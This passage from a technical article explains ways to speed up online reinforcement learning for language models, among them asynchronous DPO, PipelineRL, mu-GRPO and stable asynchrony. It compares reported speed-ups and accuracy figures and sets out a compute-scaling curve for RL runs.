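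The method depends on how well training works with answers from a slightly earlier version of the model. In summarisation tests, PPO did best with fresh answers but deteriorated as the number of updates per batch rose from 1 to 64. Online DPO deteriorated least. Older answers did less harm when the language model was larger, but enlarging the reward model didn't help.

Further experiments used the remaining idle time, but this increased drift. When training was the bottleneck, the generating GPU produced four answers per prompt instead of two, and DPO trained on the best and worst. The model reached the same win rate 2.5 times as fast as with alternating training, but at a higher KL divergence. When generation was the bottleneck, repeated updates on each batch raised the win rate of the two smaller models but again increased drift.

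Later systems also avoid waiting for the slowest answer. In PipelineRL, which Khatri and colleagues adopted, the generating GPUs receive new weights in the middle of an answer and continue generating. This reached about the same final performance as finishing a large batch before each weight refresh, with much less computation. A maximum lag of eight updates worked best. Nemotron 3 Super was trained with the same technique in all its RL stages. In a test of the training framework *MOLT* (2026), asynchronous training completed 12,000 updates in 69 hours, compared with 165 hours for synchronous training on the same 16 GPUs. Overlapping generation and training can at most double the speed. The speed-up was larger because no update had to wait for the longest answer.

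Updates get noisier as the answers used for training get older, because correcting for the lag can give a few answers very large weights. If 99 answers have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 50, the batch is equivalent to only about 8.5 equally weighted answers by the standard formula for effective sample size. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the learning rate when the effective sample size falls, and reports stable training with answers up to 128 updates old.

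### Fewer handovers between systems

Tian and colleagues' $\mu$-GRPO saves time even when generation and training alternate, because it sends new weights to the generation software only four times per run, compared with 1,024 times for standard GRPO. Each time, the system has to gather the weights from multiple GPUs, transfer them and convert them to a different layout.

$\mu$-GRPO also makes better use of memory. A system that switches between generation and training every few updates usually keeps the optimiser's data loaded during generation, because reloading it would take too long. $\mu$-GRPO switches only four times, so it can clear the full training state, which is 128 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model (see the first table), and use the space to generate more answers at once.

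The table compares the measured speed-ups. "Before" means standard GRPO in the $\mu$-GRPO rows and alternating training in the others. MOLT's accuracy figures come from halfway through the run.

| Method and task | Speed-up | Result before | Result after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous online DPO, chat (Noukhovitch and colleagues) | 1.6× | 57.2% | 57.2% |
| Asynchronous online DPO, GSM8K (Noukhovitch and colleagues) | 1.7× | 52.2% | 52.6% |
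| Asynchronous training, maths (*MOLT*) | 2.4× | 48.9% | 48.8% |
| $\mu$-GRPO, maths, average of five models (Tian and colleagues) | 1.5× | 43.2% | 43.5% |
| $\mu$-GRPO, coding (Tian and colleagues) | 2.2× | 39.3% | 38.6% |

Tian and colleagues report a speed-up of around 2× for $\mu$-GRPO in their abstract, which is more than their average on maths. Qwen3-Base-8B raises that average, because $\mu$-GRPO ran 2.2 times as fast on it, but accuracy fell by 2 points. The mean speed-up on the other four models is about 1.35×.

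Training on old data can be combined with asynchronous operation. With generation and training running in parallel, $\mu$-GRPO took 17.4 hours and GRPO took 22.3, and their accuracy was nearly equal. The trainer's idle time fell from 24% to under 1%.

### Compute in large runs

Savings of this size matter because online runs have grown very large. Khatri and colleagues' study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200s, and a single run on an 8-billion-parameter model took 100,000. Li's DPO run on a 7-billion-parameter model took 6 GPU-hours on older H100s. The two runs had very different aims, so these figures show how widely compute use varies but not how much compute each method needs to reach the same result.

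Khatri and colleagues found that the returns on this spending follow a predictable curve. If $R_0$ is the share of problems solved at the start, $A$ the ceiling and $C$ the compute spent, the share solved is

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the compute that achieves half the possible gain and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. With $B = 2$, twice $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ achieves 80% of the gain, four times achieves 94% and eight times achieves 98.5%. The last doubling costs as much as everything before it and adds less than a twentieth of the gain.

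A curve fitted to the first half of the 100,000-hour run closely predicted the second half. Developers can therefore compare methods on shorter runs, though not on very short ones, because some methods that led early levelled off at lower performance. A much larger mixture-of-experts model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its RL compute, although each answer from a larger model generally costs more to serve.

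Public figures on RL's share of total training compute are scarce. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek spent 100,000 H800 GPU-hours on RL for R1-Zero, an early-2025 reasoning model, which was 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They also cite OpenAI for a more than tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to o3, and xAI for a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Neither increase comes with a figure for pretraining compute, so RL's share can't be calculated from them.
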